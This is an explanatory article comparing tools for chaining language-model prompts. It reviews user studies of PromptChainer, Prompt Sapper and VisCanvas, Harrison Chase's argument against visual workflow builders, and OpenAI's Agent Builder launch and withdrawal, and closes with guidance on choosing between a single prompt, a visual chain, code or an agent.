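All four users built the chain they had planned, with 5.5 nodes on average. This is a modest success, because nobody rated what the chains produced, and one chain produced a story that contradicted itself. In the earlier AI Chains experiment, outside raters had compared the finished texts.

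### What they built, and why they split it

P1 and P2 built chains with branches. P1 made a music chatbot, and P2 made a chain that wrote product descriptions. In P2's chain, a classifier labelled each attribute from a product review as "high end", "discount" or "generic", and each label led to a different prompt for the description.

P3 and P4 built up content in stages, as P4's story chain did in going from an outline to paragraphs.

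Wu and colleagues had mainly expected people to split tasks that were too hard for a single prompt, but P3 and P4 had other reasons as well. P3 knew that one prompt could list activities for a summer holiday, but built a step that listed activities in general and a classifier that picked out the summer ones, so that they could "switch the classifier for any other time or variables". P4 had noticed that the model's top suggestion was often not their favourite, so they built a chain that wrote three outlines and let them choose and edit one before the chain continued.

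Both reasons still apply to newer models. A current model can write a short story from one request, but P4 would still need to pick a favorite from three outlines. P3's flexibility requires the chain to make an extra model call and generate ideas that it then discards. This is only worthwhile if somebody switches the classifier later, and Wu and colleagues don't report anyone doing so.

The participants also worked in different ways. P1 laid out the whole plan by connecting empty placeholder nodes, then filled in the prompts. The other three worked on one node at a time. P2 ran and tested each node carefully before adding the next, while P3 and P4 moved on with rough prompts and refined them after they had a complete draft.

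It helps to draft prompts roughly at first, because someone who spends twenty minutes polishing the first prompt may then discover that the third step can't work. Wu and colleagues would like the tool to encourage rough drafts, for example by suggesting that users start with one or two examples per prompt. Users could then sketch several chains quickly and compare them, which earlier research on prototyping had linked to better results.

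Participants arrived with prompts they had already worked on, which may have kept them from exploring beyond their first design. They also chose their own tasks and had only an hour, so they may have picked tasks that split easily. The study didn't compare PromptChainer with any other tool, so it can't show whether the four would have done as well with a single prompt or a script.

### How much code the chains needed

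Wu and colleagues counted 27 model nodes, 13 ready-made helper nodes and 4 custom JavaScript nodes in eight chains, including those of the pilot users. Of the model nodes, 13 generated new material, 7 sorted inputs into categories, and 7 rearranged existing text.

Terry and colleagues conclude that ready-made helpers could cover most needs. The ratio supports this, but they designed the tool around the pilot users' difficulties, so its helpers should suit those users' chains. Four scripts in eight chains is also a lot for a tool aimed partly at people who don't program, and P4 needed the facilitator's help with the script that added "The End".

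### A comparison with Python

A later paper, *Prompt Sapper* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), compares a visual editor with Python, which the PromptChainer study did not do. The editor builds chains from blocks instead of boxes and lines, and supports loops, variables and several models. The researchers asked 18 people aged 18 to 25 to build small applications with the editor and with Python. All had learned Python, but ten had at most a year of programming experience.

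Participants used the tools in varying order on task sets of similar difficulty. In one set, they built a bot that answered questions, gave it a separate prompt for questions about code, let it continue for as long as the user wished, and finally had it store the conversation for a second model to summarise. The average times, in seconds, were:

| What participants had to add | Python | Prompt Sapper |
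|---|---|---|
| A call to a model | 475 | 156 |
| A branch | 575 | 530 |
| A loop | 509 | 360 |
| A variable and a second model | 808 | 644 |
| Whole set | 2,366 | 1,689 |

Participants were 29% faster with Prompt Sapper overall, with no significant difference in correctness. But nearly half of the time saved came from the first task, which was to call a model. Screen recordings showed people searching the documentation for the right call and confusing the settings of two OpenAI models, because the input was called "prompt" for one and "messages" for the other. Participants saved only 45 seconds on branching, where one might expect a visual tool to help most.

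A coding assistant can now write those calls, so the 29% probably overstates what a similar tool would save today. The participants also received a written outline of how to approach each task, so the experiment tested how fast they could build something without having to plan it themselves.

Cheng and colleagues studied planning separately, with 12 university students. One assistant in Prompt Sapper asked them questions to clarify what they wanted, and another drafted a chain from the result. Of the 24 chains it generated, 18 ran unchanged and the other six needed minor prompt changes.

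A chain that runs may still do the wrong thing, and most of the students said they would need to add steps or adjust prompts. The study also had no comparison group that planned without the assistants. Even so, the result is encouraging for people who find it hard to split a task. Participants in the AI Chains experiment improved chains that researchers had designed for them, and a model can now supply that starting point.

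### A comparison with chat

Many people would rather type requests into a chat than draw boxes. In *VisCanvas*, Ueno, Danzy and colleagues (2026) compared a canvas with a chat for making charts from data. VisCanvas puts charts and the instructions for them in nodes on a canvas, with lines showing how one led to another. The chat tool had the same suggestions and chart editors but arranged the work as a conversation. The comparison tests the canvas as a place to work with a model, and only indirectly tests building chains.

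Twenty graduate students in computer science used both tools, with up to 20 minutes on each to explore a dataset and record at least four insights. They reported similar workloads with the two tools, made similar numbers of charts (about nine on the canvas and eight in the chat), and examined similar numbers of variable combinations.

Participants took different routes in the chat and on the canvas. Eight worked in a single line in the chat, but only one did so on the canvas, where most branched. For open-ended exploration, 14 of the 20 preferred the canvas. For answering a specific question, 10 preferred the chat, 8 the canvas, and 2 had no preference. One student liked the chat for targeted work because it let them concentrate on one chart at a time.

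The canvas therefore seems most useful when someone wants to see several alternatives at once. Nobody judged whether the branching led to better insights. People who know less about data and software might also find the canvas more of a burden than these students did.

### When the parts depend on each other

P4's story was about a character called Morris who hated eating flies. The opening sentences were consistent with this, but the last sentence implied that he liked them ("none of them tasted as good as flies"). The chain wrote each paragraph in a separate run, so the model had no access to the earlier paragraphs when it wrote the last one.

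The same separation had helped in the AI Chains feedback task, where each set of suggestions could stand alone, but each paragraph of a story must agree with everything before it.

One pilot user had a similar problem and added an input node to track earlier outputs by hand. Wu and colleagues leave a better solution to future research on steps that run in parallel but depend on each other.

One fix is to give each paragraph step the story so far. The steps must then run one after another, which takes longer, and a mistake in the second paragraph can affect the fifth. The last steps also send the model nearly the whole story. For a short story, a single prompt would be simpler, with a separate outline step only if the user wants to choose the outline.

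### When the canvas becomes hard to follow

P1 had trouble tracing names back to the original message even though they had planned the whole chain in advance. A line between two nodes looks the same whether it carries one name or twenty. Wu and colleagues suggest drawing the path from input to output, which would help because it shows the data as well as the connections. They took the idea from Python Tutor, a website that visualises how a program runs.

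A more familiar problem with larger chains is that they have too many boxes and lines. In *Not Another Workflow Builder* (2025), Harrison Chase of LangChain gives this as one reason the company never built a visual editor, although users had asked for one from the start. The other reason he gives is that such editors are still hard for the average non-technical person to use.

Chase argues that visual builders face competition from both agents and code. For simple tasks, an agent needs only a prompt and some tools, which should be easier to set up than a diagram. For complex tasks with many branches, code is easier to manage. That leaves visual workflows with tasks of medium complexity, and Chase expects this range to shrink as agents become reliable at more tasks and models make code easier to write.

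Chase has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because LangChain makes LangGraph, the code-based tool that the article recommends for complex workflows. The article also contains no measurements. But Chase acknowledges that n8n and similar products solve a real problem and let non-technical people build "fantastic things".

The complaint about complexity is plausible, since P1 had trouble with a chain of only a few nodes. But most of the public n8n workflows that Tang and colleagues examined were not simple sequences, so many people do manage more complex structures on a canvas, although this sample leaves out those who gave up.

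The complaint about beginners is harder to assess because none of the three studies tested how an average office worker does without help. Wu and colleagues studied Google employees with some exposure to language models, and the two later studies mostly recruited computing students.

Coding models have improved a great deal since Chase wrote, which strengthens the case for code. But someone who can't read code must still rely on tests, or on the model, to find out why an invoice came out wrong. A diagram with a preview at each step gives that person something to inspect, if the diagram is small enough to read.

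### OpenAI's Agent Builder

Chase was responding to a launch the day before. OpenAI released Agent Builder, a visual canvas for workflows, as a beta on October 6, 2025, according to its announcement, *Introducing AgentKit* (2025). Ramp, a finance company and early customer, said the tool had cut the time for each round of changes by 70%, though a quotation in a launch announcement is weak evidence.

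Agent Builder's design was close to PromptChainer's. In an example from OpenAI's *Node reference*, one node classifies a query and an if/else node sends it to the right agent, much as the classifiers do in the music chatbot. A "transform" node reshapes outputs, and a "human approval" node pauses the workflow for a person's approval, for instance before it sends an email. Agent Builder also had loops for jobs that must repeat until a condition holds.

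On June 3, 2026, less than eight months after the launch, OpenAI announced that it was winding the product down. It scheduled the removal for November 30, 2026, and Ganglani (2026), in *Tested*, still gave that date two days beforehand. OpenAI directed users who wanted to keep their workflows as code to its Agents SDK, a toolkit for programmers. For jobs better suited to plain-language instructions, it recommended Workspace Agents in ChatGPT. Chase had described the same two alternatives.

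The match is striking, but OpenAI didn't say in its announcement that the canvas had failed. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that the company began to retire its platform for evaluating models and its reusable prompts on the same day. Neither is a visual builder, so the company may simply have been trimming its developer platform.

Agent Builder also had users who wanted to keep it. In the forum thread *Deprecation notice* (2026), a developer who used it for several clients objected that having to run the backend would make the service uneconomic. To them, losing OpenAI's hosting mattered at least as much as losing the diagram. n8n was still in active development in late November, according to Ganglani. A company can withdraw a visual builder for many reasons, so one withdrawal is weak evidence about whether people find such tools useful.

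### Choosing a tool

The cheapest test is to write one good prompt and run it on a dozen real inputs, including awkward ones. If the results are good enough, there is little reason to build anything larger. If they aren't, the way they fail helps with the choice:

| Tool | Good reasons to use it | Reasons to look elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | The parts must agree with each other, as in a short story | Someone needs to check or change the work partway through |
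| Visual chain | The steps are known, and people who don't program need to see and edit them | The diagram no longer fits on a screen, or most new steps need custom code |
| Code | There are many branches or loops, or every change needs automatic tests | Nobody on the team can maintain it |
| Agent | The right steps depend on what turns up along the way | A certain check must happen every time, or mistakes are costly to undo |

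A task's complexity alone is a poor guide to whether its steps should be fixed. An invoice workflow may have only a few steps, but if it must always check for duplicates before paying, a fixed sequence is safer than an agent that might skip the check. Researching an unfamiliar supplier is a larger task, but it is hard to draw in advance because each search depends on the results of the last one.

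Whether a visual editor helps also depends on who will maintain the result. A designer can use one to quickly try three ways of writing a product description. If thousands of customers will depend on the best version, an engineer may need to rebuild it in code, and the diagram can serve as the specification.

The tools can also be combined. With three boxes on a canvas, a company could have an agent look up a supplier's missing details, ordinary code compare the invoice with earlier ones, and a person approve the payment.
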